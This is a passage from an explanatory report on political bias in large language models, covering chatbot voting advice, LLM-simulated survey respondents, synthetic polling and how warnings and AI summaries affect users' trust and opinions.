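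The team then created fictitious voters from the candidates' own answers and asked several chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, a long-established centre-right party, as the first choice. A left-leaning model would not obviously favour Liberal Alliance, so a left-wing lean alone can't explain the pattern.

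An earlier Dutch test is the best evidence that chatbots don't always steer people to the centre. The privacy regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides before the October 2025 election (*AP warns*, 2025). The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Polls suggested that the two would win just over a third of the vote between them, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*.

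The PVV received 30% of chatbots' voting recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The chatbots hardly ever recommended smaller parties, even when a voter's preferences exactly matched those parties' positions. The privacy regulator described the result as a polarised picture of Dutch politics.

One possible explanation is that both parties were among the front-runners, so the models' training data probably contained far more about them than about a small party with a similar programme. The recommendations would then be extreme even if the chatbots' own answers were not, and they would depend more on how much people write about a party than on how many agree with it. The regulator's test can't confirm this because it compared the chatbots' recommendations with voting guides.

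In Norway, *An Examination of the Party Leanings of Large Language Models* (Bungum, Huang and Bakken, 2026) asked models to complete a voting guide as a neutral observer and found centrist leanings. Asking for neutrality is close to asking for centrist answers, so the result is weaker evidence of how the models answer by default.

### Lean, spread and extremity

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three properties as one. Lean is the difference between a model's average answer and the public's. Spread is how much its answers to the same question vary, and extremity is how far they are from the centre of the scale. For a single question they are related:

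mean squared distance from the centre = variance + (mean − centre)²

A model that gives the same answer every time has no variance, but it can still be extreme if that answer is at one end of the scale. The table uses the earlier example of 100 people, with seven heavy posters at +3 and three at −3 on a scale centred on 0, and adds a chatbot that always answers −1.

| Source of the answers | Mean | Variance | Mean squared distance from the centre |
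|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people | 0.12 | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| Their 450 posts | 0.96 | 6.48 | 7.40 |
| The chatbot | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The chatbot is less extreme than the people and far less extreme than the posts. But its mean is 1.12 points from the people's mean, while the posts' mean is only 0.84 points away. Whether someone would prefer the chatbot or the posts therefore depends on whether they worry more about extremity or lean.

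Low variation in answers seems to be common in current models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gave 25 models scenarios with two possible actions. Even where people split about evenly, a model's repeated answers usually agreed more than 90% of the time. Using several models didn't restore this variety, because they tended to choose the same action. The scenarios were not specifically political, but the pattern resembles what Santurkar and Durmus found in 2023. Heavy posters, by contrast, usually include people on both sides.

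Political lean can also distort a model's estimates of public opinion. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to estimate how Americans saw the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. Polls showed a nearly even split on Kamala Harris, but many models estimated that 60% to 80% or more viewed her favourably. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller and changed direction depending on the poll. A model can overestimate Harris's popularity without favouring her, for instance if her supporters wrote more of the text it learned from.

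Models' answers are less extreme on average than those of the most partisan posters, but this varies by question. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), three of six models gave the statement that climate change is an important problem the maximum score of 2.00, and Grok gave it 1.88. Expert agreement could explain these scores, which show that an answer can match expert opinion without being moderate. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-4o mini's score of −1.96 on whether the global distribution of wealth is fair, since fairness is a question of values that experts can't settle by measuring inequality.

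## Models used in place of survey respondents

A chatbot's own answers are a poor substitute for a poll, but a model can also answer as a person described in the prompt. Researchers might describe a 45-year-old Republican woman with a high school diploma and ask how she feels about immigrants. Repeating this with thousands of different descriptions produces poll-like results without interviews. Academics call the results simulated respondents or "silicon samples".

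Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, designed the method to correct for the fact that internet users, who write most of a model's training text, don't match the population. They take the descriptions from a representative survey, so that each kind of person appears as often as in real life:

share giving an answer = Σ (share of people with a profile) × (probability of the answer for that profile)

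When the profiles given to a model are weighted to match the population, people over 65 count for 20% of the answers if they make up 20% of adults, even if they wrote only 5% of the training text. This corrects the balance between groups but not within them. If the over-65s who post are angrier than those who only read, a model may answer for all of them as the angry ones would, and weighting the profiles can't fix that. Argyle and colleagues accept that the method works only if the model gets each group's answers right.

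### The first results and the first rebuttal

Argyle's team described participants in the American National Election Studies by characteristics such as race, age, party and ideology, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about how each person voted. The shares below count only votes for the two main parties.

| Election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Individual votes matched | Matched among pure independents |
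|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 results. But the descriptions included each person's party, which makes most votes easy to guess. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in all three years and did little better than chance for independents.

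In another test, GPT-3 predicted one of a person's survey answers from their real answers to eleven other questions, and the relationships between answers closely resembled those in the survey. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), models instead filled in the whole 2016 questionnaire from scratch. A simple classifier could tell the simulated people from the real ones with more than 99% accuracy, so completing a real person's questionnaire is evidently much easier for a model than inventing a realistic person.

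Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, tested ChatGPT on the same election survey. They gave it descriptions of 7,530 participants from 2016 and 2020 and asked it to rate political, racial and religious groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), generating about 30 answers for each participant. ChatGPT ranked the groups in roughly the right order, and every average rating was within one standard deviation of the real average. This is a loose test, because one standard deviation was around 20 points on some of these questions.

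The averages also hid errors within the parties. Simulated partisans' ratings of parties and ideological groups were often 10 to 20 points too extreme. Simulated Democrats in particular rated liberals higher, and conservatives lower, than real Democrats did. The table compares how much more warmly partisans rated their own side than the other.

| Measure | Real partisans | Simulated partisans |
|---|---|---|
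| Average gap between the two ratings | 55.2 | 59.9 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| People needed to detect the rise since 2012 | 129 | 16 |

A researcher who used ChatGPT to plan a survey could recruit too few people. The last row shows that 16 people would appear to be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change, when the real data show that 129 are needed.

Bisbee's team also estimated how traits such as age and education relate to the ratings. In 48% of cases the simulated data gave a significantly different estimate from the real data, and about a third of those estimates had the opposite sign. The same prompt also produced different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had changed the model.

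### Typical supporters or vocal ones

Simulated partisans who are too hostile sound like the people who post most about politics. Because people who post more contribute more training data, their views could produce errors as large as those Bisbee reported. Suppose that 90 of 100 Democrats rate Republicans at 30 and post once each, while the other ten rate them at 5 and post 36 times each. The average rating is 27.5 across people but 10 across posts. A model that learned Democrats' feelings from these posts would rate Republicans 17.5 points too low.

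Activity weighting doesn't explain the missing variety. In this example, the ratings vary more across posts than across people, while ChatGPT's ratings varied much less than the public's. If the gaps in Bisbee's table roughly followed a bell curve, about 13% of real partisans would rate their own side less than 20 points above the other, and another 13% would rate it more than 90 points above. Among simulated partisans, the figures would be under 1% and about 3%. These percentages are approximate because real ratings stop at 0 and 100, but they suggest that ChatGPT left out both lukewarm supporters and the most hostile ones. Its typical partisan was a committed party loyalist, somewhat more hostile than the average real partisan.

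GPT-3 showed no such exaggeration in Argyle's test of how people describe the two parties' supporters. Human judges rated 41.0% of its word lists as extreme, compared with 39.8% of lists by real people. They also found it harder to guess the supposed writer's party from GPT-3's lists. The studies used different models and tasks, but the wording of the prompts may also help explain the different results. Argyle's prompts were in the first person ("I am male"), while Bisbee's main ones were in the second ("You are"). When Bisbee's team used the first person, the exaggeration shrank, although the ratings became less accurate overall.

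People tend to overestimate how extreme the other side is. *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* suggests that a model told to play someone else may reproduce this misperception, in which case its answers would resemble what outsiders believe about a group. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) cites related work by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who found that models miss the range of views within identity groups.

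Shor's paper, an unfinished draft, compares models' answers with those of more than 17,000 Americans on 30 policy questions. The models relied heavily on party, and in the draft's comparison by party, every model but one was least accurate for Republicans. GPT-4.1 nano, for example, had a median error of 8 percentage points for Democrats and 24 for Republicans. On a scale estimated from all 30 questions, nearly every model seems to have placed the parties further apart than they are. This may reflect too much party conformity more than too much extremism, because someone who takes their party's side on every question ends up at the far end of such a scale even if none of their answers is radical.

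None of these studies traces the exaggeration to social media posts. Shor and colleagues mention online text only as a possible reason for a related error, in which models overestimate how politically alike people's friends are. A model that copied people's misperceptions or relied too heavily on a party label would also produce exaggerated partisans, even if every user posted equally often.

Researchers could check whether ChatGPT's simulated partisans answer more like the frequent posters or the silent users in each party. The 2020 election study that Bisbee used also asked people how often they posted about politics, and Törnberg used that question to identify vocal users. A closer match with the frequent posters would not prove that their posts caused the resemblance, but a closer match with the silent users would be strong evidence against that explanation.

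### Differences of the wrong size, in the wrong places

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) give a more general account of what goes wrong. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared each simulated respondent's answers to 15 questions with the participant's own. The profiles included personal values as well as country and other characteristics.

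Answers can vary because people have different profiles or because people with the same profile disagree. The table shows how much variation comes from each source, scaled so that the total for real people is 1. The models' last two figures are derived from percentages in the paper.

| Source | Explained by the profile | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
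| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Gemini's total variation looks almost right only because too much variation between profiles offsets too little within them. Asking again doesn't restore the missing disagreement, since repeated answers for the same profile varied only 12% as much as answers from real people with that profile. The models tended to rely on whichever profile detail was closest in meaning to the question, which fits the heavy use of party labels in political polls.

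A simulated respondent's answers correlated at only 0.28 (Gemini) or 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the person it was built from. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found that three models predicted individuals' answers only slightly better than chance. For half of the questions, the models produced arguments for the same side whatever the person's profile.

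Other researchers find that models make groups seem too similar. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls* (2025), Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues examined four subjects in the World Values Survey: happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They found that models' answers varied too little and leaned strongly in one direction on each subject, but that the direction changed arbitrarily from one subject to the next. A pollster therefore could not correct this error by shifting every result the same way.

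These findings seem to conflict with those of Suchecki and Florès, but the profiles were different. Boelaert's contained only facts such as country, age and marital status, while Suchecki and Florès's included values and Bisbee's included party. Models may give too little weight to demographic details and too much to details that resemble an opinion. Two experiments that changed only the profile suggest that a few details account for most of its effect. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential details, the variation explained by the profile fell by about half. Bisbee's team found that ChatGPT's errors were about as large with political details alone as with the full profile. With demographic details alone, they grew sharply for ratings of parties, ideological groups and some others.

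In *Population Fidelity* (September 2026), da Silva, Lukk and colleagues reanalysed Boelaert's data and added newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They separately measured how accurate each group's answers were, how much groups differed, and which groups differed from which. These invented figures on support for a policy show why all three matter.

| Source | Under 30 | 30 to 60 | Over 60 | Average | Average error |
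|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 0 points |
| Model that erases differences | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13 points |
| Model that exaggerates them | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 13 points |
| Model that misplaces them | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 13 points |

All three models get the national figure right and have the same average error, but each would mislead someone studying how age affects opinion.

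Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but giving every group the overall average did at least as well in 157 of them. The median score for identifying which groups resembled each other was only 0.06. Of 52 combinations that used current models without extra training, 43 made groups too similar and nine made them too different. Only one of those nine did even slightly well at placing the differences between the right groups.

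### Asking for the whole distribution

A researcher can also ask a model what percentage of a group would choose each answer, without simulating individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier compared the two approaches in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (March 2026), using GPT-4o mini, 84 policy questions and 20 groups of Americans defined by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they either asked for 20 individual answers or made a single request for percentages.

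The percentages were closer to the real survey in 77% of cases. They also came much closer to the real variety of opinion. The standard deviation was 0.42 too low with individual answers but only 0.04 too high with percentages. GPT-4o mini's training data ran until October 2023, seven months after the survey's release, so the data might have included summaries of the results.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows the same problem in a model that correctly described a group's answers as splitting 70% to 30% but didn't reproduce that split in its individual answers. Argyle's method depends on individual answers, so it can fail even when the model has the right information.

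In *Speak vs. Know* (October 2026), Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked three open models about the World Values Survey and compared the percentages each model stated with the probabilities it assigned to its own possible answers. The two methods gave different most likely answers for 37% of questions.

Their remedy is to mix the model's stated percentages with its answer probabilities. Suppose a model is asked how a group would split and outputs 45% for A, 40% for B and 15% for C, but when asked to answer as a member of the group it gives B a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. Weighting the stated percentages at 90% and the answer probabilities at 10% gives A 41%, B 45% and C 14%. B is now ahead, as in the model's actual answers, but the rest of the estimate changes little.

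Across six models and three sets of questions, mixing raised agreement with the model's most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%. It also increased the distance from real opinion from 28.8% to 33.8%, measured as the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The mixture therefore describes the model better, but a pollster describing the public would do better with the stated percentages alone.

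Even a model's stated percentages can look accurate for the wrong reason. OLMo 3.1's matched survey answers from Mongolia more closely than those from all but one of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so a vague guess scored well. Stated percentages can also reflect a model's political errors, such as inflated estimates of Kamala Harris's popularity.

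### Why the verdicts differ

*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups and found that 29% reached positive conclusions. Many of those conclusions rest on narrow tests. About 30% of the positive papers did not compare several demographic categories or look within them, and 47% did not specify which racial groups they studied. More than a third of all the papers did not define the population their findings applied to, and most of those that did covered only the United States.

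Success also depends on whether researchers compare national averages or individuals. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of the European Social Survey in which adding a person's country to the profile raised the median correlation between real and simulated national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The same study found almost no ability to predict individuals, with or without the country. Two papers could therefore disagree about whether the method is useful and both be right about their own tests.

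### Training on survey data

Developers can also fine-tune a model, meaning they continue its training, on real survey answers instead of changing the prompt. Da Silva and colleagues applied a version of this called CultureLLM to six open models, using World Values Survey answers from Germany or Mexico. They then tested the models on four questions that were not in the training data.

Training on German answers improved the combined score for accuracy and group differences in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23. Training on Mexican answers improved it in 19 and lowered it in 23. The Mexican training brought the models' average answers closer to Mexico's, but it also made their answers for different groups within the country even more alike. The method teaches a model one typical answer per country, so the training examples contain nothing about how Mexicans differ from each other.

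Other methods train a model on the full distribution of a country's answers, or on separate results for each subgroup. The researchers tried both on one small model. Training on countries' full distributions preserved group differences better than CultureLLM did, but the model trained on subgroup results still misplaced the subgroups. The methods used different training data, so this was not a controlled comparison.

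A model can match the public's answers to each question separately and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half the public supports one policy, half supports another, and nobody supports both. If a model gets both percentages right but treats the answers as unrelated, a quarter of its simulated respondents will support both.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for errors of this kind in OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned on posts from Reddit communities such as r/AskAGerman. These models matched groups' answers to single questions better than an ordinary model told to play a member of each group. Reddit posts evidently carry some information about group opinion, even though their writers are self-selected. The role-playing model, however, was marginally better at reproducing which answers go together, and neither model came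 close to the real pattern. The comparison used the average answers of only ten overlapping groups, so the small difference between the models deserves little weight.

Small groups pose a problem that better training methods can't fully solve. Shor's survey included only 121 Black Republicans. Even in a perfect random sample of that size, the margin of error on an evenly split question would be about 9 points, so a model trained to copy their answers would also copy a good deal of sampling error. Small group size was not the main source of error in Shor's own test, though. GPT-3.5 was off by an average of 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans, compared with 21 for Black Democrats and 17 for white Democrats.

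### Synthetic polling in practice

Companies already use simulated respondents in market research. Suchecki and Florès describe a method that PyMC Labs developed with the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. A language model writes a short comment about a product idea, and software converts the comment into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. In tests against 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method's ranking of products by how much people wanted to buy them was about 90% as reliable as repeating the human survey. A company choosing which of several toothpastes to develop mainly needs the right ranking, which is easier to predict than the percentage of voters who support a law.

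Verasight, a survey company, has tested the method on political polls. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes the first test, which used the profiles of 1,500 real respondents from June 2025 and estimated Donald Trump's approval rating to within about 4 percentage points. Among subgroups, the average error on the same question was more than 10 points. Results were also poor for new questions and for less partisan ones. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put questions submitted by other researchers to 2,000 real adults and a matching simulated sample. The simulation failed on both political and non-political subjects.

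Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents* describes the company's attempt to build the best simulation it could. It concludes that simulated samples can recover the overall partisan pattern on a few prominent political questions but still fail on almost everything else. Verasight surveys real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its results agree with the academic studies.

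ESOMAR, an international association for the research industry, issued guidance in 2025 to help buyers evaluate synthetic data. Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for testing questionnaires, exploring ideas and comparing broad groups, but not for predicting individuals or differences within a group. They recommend that anyone validating a product look beyond its averages and check how much people with the same profile disagree.

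## Effects on trust and on beliefs about what others think

Market researchers can check simulated answers against a real survey, but people who ask a chatbot a question at home usually have nothing to check its answer against. They may not notice that the data behind the system are unrepresentative, and finding out might or might not lower their trust. A skewed answer could also give them a false idea of what the public thinks. The evidence is stronger on trust than on beliefs about the public.

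### Missing faces and wrong labels

Chen, Sundar and Jang (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, ran three online experiments with 769 participants to test whether people notice skewed training data. Participants saw a prototype that supposedly recognised emotions in faces, along with photos from its training data. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces. The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five mixtures of photos, including one in which race and emotion were unrelated. The researchers then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

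Most participants noticed no bias in the training data, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice it, often only when the sad faces were Black. Most people became suspicious only when the system performed unfairly, for example by misreading Black people's expressions but not white people's.

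People do notice some faults in training data. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a similar prototype and told them that volunteers had labelled its photos with emotions. Half saw a sample with every label right, and the others saw one with half the labels wrong. The first group rated the accuracy of the labels at 6.10 out of 7 and the second at 1.77, so hardly anyone missed the errors. People can spot a sad face labelled "happy" from a single photo, but they have to compare many photos to notice a racial skew.

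A skew toward vocal users would be even harder to see than a racial skew in photos. Race is visible in a photo, but a post doesn't show how often its author writes, and silent users leave no posts to look at. But many people already have opinions about who uses Reddit or X, so they might learn more from a platform's name than from a sample of its posts.

### How information about the data affects trust

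Chen and Sundar's participants rated the training data 3.15 points more credible, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the labels were accurate. Some participants then went straight to questions about trust. Others first saw the system classify four faces, two of Black people and two of white people. In one version it classified all four correctly, and in the biased version it classified only the two white faces correctly.

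The table shows how much accurate labels raised trust by making the data seem more credible, for participants who had watched a crowd worker label the data. Cognitive trust is belief in the system's competence, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is willingness to act on its advice.

| Type of trust | No examples shown | Unbiased examples | Biased examples |
|---|---|---|---|
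| Cognitive | +1.35 | +0.66 | +0.04 |
| Affective | +1.60 | +1.29 | +1.08 |
| Behavioural | +2.32 | +1.78 | +1.39 |

After biased examples, good labels no longer made people think the system was competent, but they still made people more willing to follow its advice. Chen and Sundar worry that this is overtrust, but they also suggest that participants may have dismissed the mistakes as a fluke because they saw only two. Willingness to follow the system was fairly low overall, averaging 3.06 out of 7. The experiment randomised the labels but not how credible people found the data, so the link between credibility and trust is partly a correlation between answers to similar questions.

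It made no significant difference whether participants watched a crowd worker label the photos or labelled some themselves. But the make-up of the data can matter when a system displays it prominently. Chen and Sundar cite an earlier experiment in which information about racially diverse training data or labellers raised people's trust, even if they later saw the system perform unfairly. A developer could therefore gain trust by publicising a diverse panel of raters, even if the panel had little effect on the model.

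### Warnings about political bias

An experiment on ChatGPT comes closest to testing what happens when people learn that a chatbot's training text leans toward one side. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed the belief with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

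Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite developers' efforts. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and one of them also saw facts and a photo linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. In both groups, Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, while Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites.

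| Message | Change in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | – |
| Data favour the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's links to that party | −0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% among those who saw no message to 22.1% among those who saw the strongest one. General trust in AI chatbots also fell, but by only 0.10 standard deviations. People who read the strongest message wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply disengaged. The general warning had no detectable effect on persuasion, which suggests that the standard disclaimers under chatbots' answers may not have much effect either.

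DiGiuseppe and Robison gave Democrats and Republicans opposite accounts of ChatGPT, and both accounts made it less persuasive. The training sets that Ceron and colleagues examined had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. If ChatGPT's training data are similar, the account given to Democrats was misleading. Yet the strongest message reduced persuasion at least as much among Democrats as among Republicans. People's trust evidently depends on what they hear about the training data, and they have no practical way to check whether it is true.

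The message for Democrats named X alongside other sources, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of X's reputation. No published experiment seems to have told people that a model learned from Reddit. DiGiuseppe and Robison also didn't tell participants that a small share of users writes most of the posts. People might react quite differently to hearing that a model learned from very frequent posters than to hearing that it learned from conservatives.

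### Perceived slant and neutral answers

Most people form their impressions of a chatbot from its answers, without being told anything about its data. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured these impressions. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers.

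On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven companies' models, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. On average, the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which people rated close to neutral. People also rated DeepSeek's models close to neutral, but in the Washington Post's later count of left- and right-leaning arguments, DeepSeek was nearly as one-sided as OpenAI. The results may differ because the two tests used different questions and possibly different model versions, but an answer can also argue for one side without sounding partisan.

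The researchers repeated the test in late summer 2025. Hall reports in his essay *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok now seemed the most left-leaning and Google's Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable slant. He also criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for using their own models to grade political bias, because models' grades often differ from people's.

When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased, better and more trustworthy, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. In the later test, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted. Partisans rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than other people did, but they still preferred the unslanted ones. This is encouraging for developers who worry that users only want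 agreement, although people may value neutrality more when rating answers in a survey than when arguing with a chatbot.

Telling a model to be neutral changes how it words an answer but not the data it was trained on, and it can hide what the public thinks. When a Google model instructed to be neutral was asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, it gave arguments for both sides and concluded that there was "no widespread consensus". Most Americans support the death penalty, so a reader could trust the neutral answer more but be left with a less accurate idea of public opinion.

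These studies asked whether chatbots lean left or right, which isn't quite the same as asking whose views they reflect. In the group that saw no message in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but most people had no strong opinion about its politics. Neither team asked whether people think a chatbot reflects the views of the public, the company that made it, or people who post online. Someone could see an answer as left-leaning and still assume that most people agree with it.

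### What summaries do to the perceived majority

Readers of social media overestimate how many users are toxic, and an AI summary could correct such errors or add new ones. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested two kinds of summary with 144 people who read simulated discussion threads. One kind described the arguments in words, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

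The percentages moved readers' opinions toward the majority more than the comments alone did. In polarised threads, the written summaries instead made the discussion seem more balanced than it was, and readers changed their opinions less. This fits the earlier concern that an answer quoting each side once can make five dissenters look like half of a community.

But false balance is sometimes the smaller error. In the earlier example of 100 people, the positive side had 52% of the people but 66% of the posts. A reader who takes an accurate count of the posts for public opinion will be 14 points off, while one who wrongly thinks the thread is evenly split will be only 2 points off. If the people were split 95 to 5, the impression of an even split would be far worse than the count.

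The experiment was small and used artificial threads, so it is better evidence that a summary's format matters than of how much it matters. Its readers could also see the comments, whereas someone using an AI search tool may see only the answer. Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment in their audit of Reddit Answers, but they did not measure what users believed after reading the tool's answers. They propose a study in which people make the same decision after reading the original threads, a combined answer or a general chatbot's reply, and then estimate how much agreement there was.

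*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 2,004 people, on readers' own opinions about four publicly debated issues. The AI summaries stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary above or among search results moved toward its position, compared with people who saw none, and the shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page. The experiment measured attitudes, intended behaviour and support for policies. Its results are a good reason to care about skewed answers, but they don't establish that readers thought other people agreed with the summary.

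Summaries can also change what people post next. In two experiments on simulated social media, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that people who saw AI summaries wrote better comments but took part less. Their comments also moved closer to the summary's wording. If platforms used such summaries widely, a later model trained on the comments would learn partly from the earlier summaries. Whether the comments would become more or less representative depends on who stops commenting, which a drop in total participation doesn't show.

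### Chatbots and polarisation

If chatbots make people's opinions more moderate, as Burn-Murdoch's simulations suggested, a skew toward extreme posts might matter less. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) tested for this moderating effect in two experiments in which 1,035 Americans chatted with a bot. One bot argued firmly against the participant's view on one of four polarised topics, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. Another also argued against the participant's view but asked questions and acknowledged other positions. A third talked about something non-political.

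People who faced either kind of counterargument ended up with less extreme views than those who had the non-political chat. The more receptive bot also made people feel warmer toward those who disagreed with them, more aware of the limits of their knowledge, and more willing to have such conversations again.

The bots had instructions to oppose each participant's most polarised view, so almost any successful persuasion would have counted as moderation. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot designed to reduce extremity can do so. They are weaker support for Burn-Murdoch's claim about ordinary chatbots, which don't normally pick out a user's strongest opinion and argue against it. The same methods could presumably push people with mild views toward an extreme.

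In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) examined millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They scored each comment's politics by comparing its wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less toxic, by enough to move a typical comment to around the 20th percentile of toxicity.

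The increase in polarisation came mostly from people who had commented less often. Their comments also showed stronger signs of AI assistance, such as greater length and more predictable wording. Wang and colleagues found that comments with these signs tended to echo the post they replied to. This strengthened agreement within each side more than it softened disagreement between them. Very active users became less hostile and barely more polarised.

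This complicates the usual view that the heaviest posters write the extreme text. Infrequent users write few of the comments, so the shift would be smaller in training text, where each comment counts separately, than in a count of authors. But AI-assisted comments are longer, so they would more often pass a minimum length like Dolma's, which would increase the shift in training text.

### A withdrawn result

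Studies that compare Reddit before and after ChatGPT need careful checking, because many other things changed over the same years. Fengming Liu, a researcher at the University of Chicago, reported in August 2026 that conservative Reddit users began writing more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressive users did not. In November he withdrew the claim in Liu (2026), *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*.

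Liu's original analysis converted each comment into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. With the program he used, longer comments scored as more similar simply because they were longer. When he cut the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10, their average similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904, a change eight times as large as the effect he had reported. Conservative users' comments in r/AskConservatives had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022 and then leveled off, which Liu had mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT.

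He reanalysed all 6,056,593 comments with a better program and compared only comments of similar length.

| Estimate, in standard deviations | Original measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in similarity among conservatives in r/AskConservatives | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Conservatives' jump minus progressives' | 2.38 | 0.04 |

Neither corrected figure differs significantly from zero. Liu also calculated the gap between the two sides' jumps for more than 2,000 other dates, and the gap at ChatGPT's release ranked at only the 60th percentile. The original finding had passed several standard statistical tests, but they all used the same faulty measure, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

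Liu's correction doesn't refute Wang's study, which used a different forum and measured political language instead of similarity. Wang and colleagues also ran tests to rule out the 2022 midterm elections and trends across Reddit as explanations. But length is a concern in their study too, because they treat longer comments as one sign of AI assistance. AI assistance could also make comments sound more like speeches in Congress without making the writer's opinions more extreme. If someone asks ChatGPT to tidy up a complaint about rich people, it might add a phrase that Democratic politicians use, and the comment would then score as more liberal. Comparing comments of equal length and having people rate their positions would help separate these explanations.

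### When lower trust is the right response

Trust in a skewed system can be too high, though developers often treat higher trust as the goal. How much trust is appropriate depends on the question. A model that learned mostly from vocal users may still explain how a tax works, because plenty of knowledgeable people write about taxes, but it is a much worse guide to what the public thinks of that tax. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings lowered trust where it was warranted, making people less willing to accept economists' well-supported views. In Chen and Sundar's experiment, people were too willing to follow a system that had just failed on every Black face.

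The example of 100 people shows why distrusting a skewed source completely isn't right either. Suppose a chatbot counts posts and reports that 66% of people support a policy, when the true figure is 52%. A reader can combine the report with an earlier guess:

new estimate = earlier guess + w × (66% − earlier guess)

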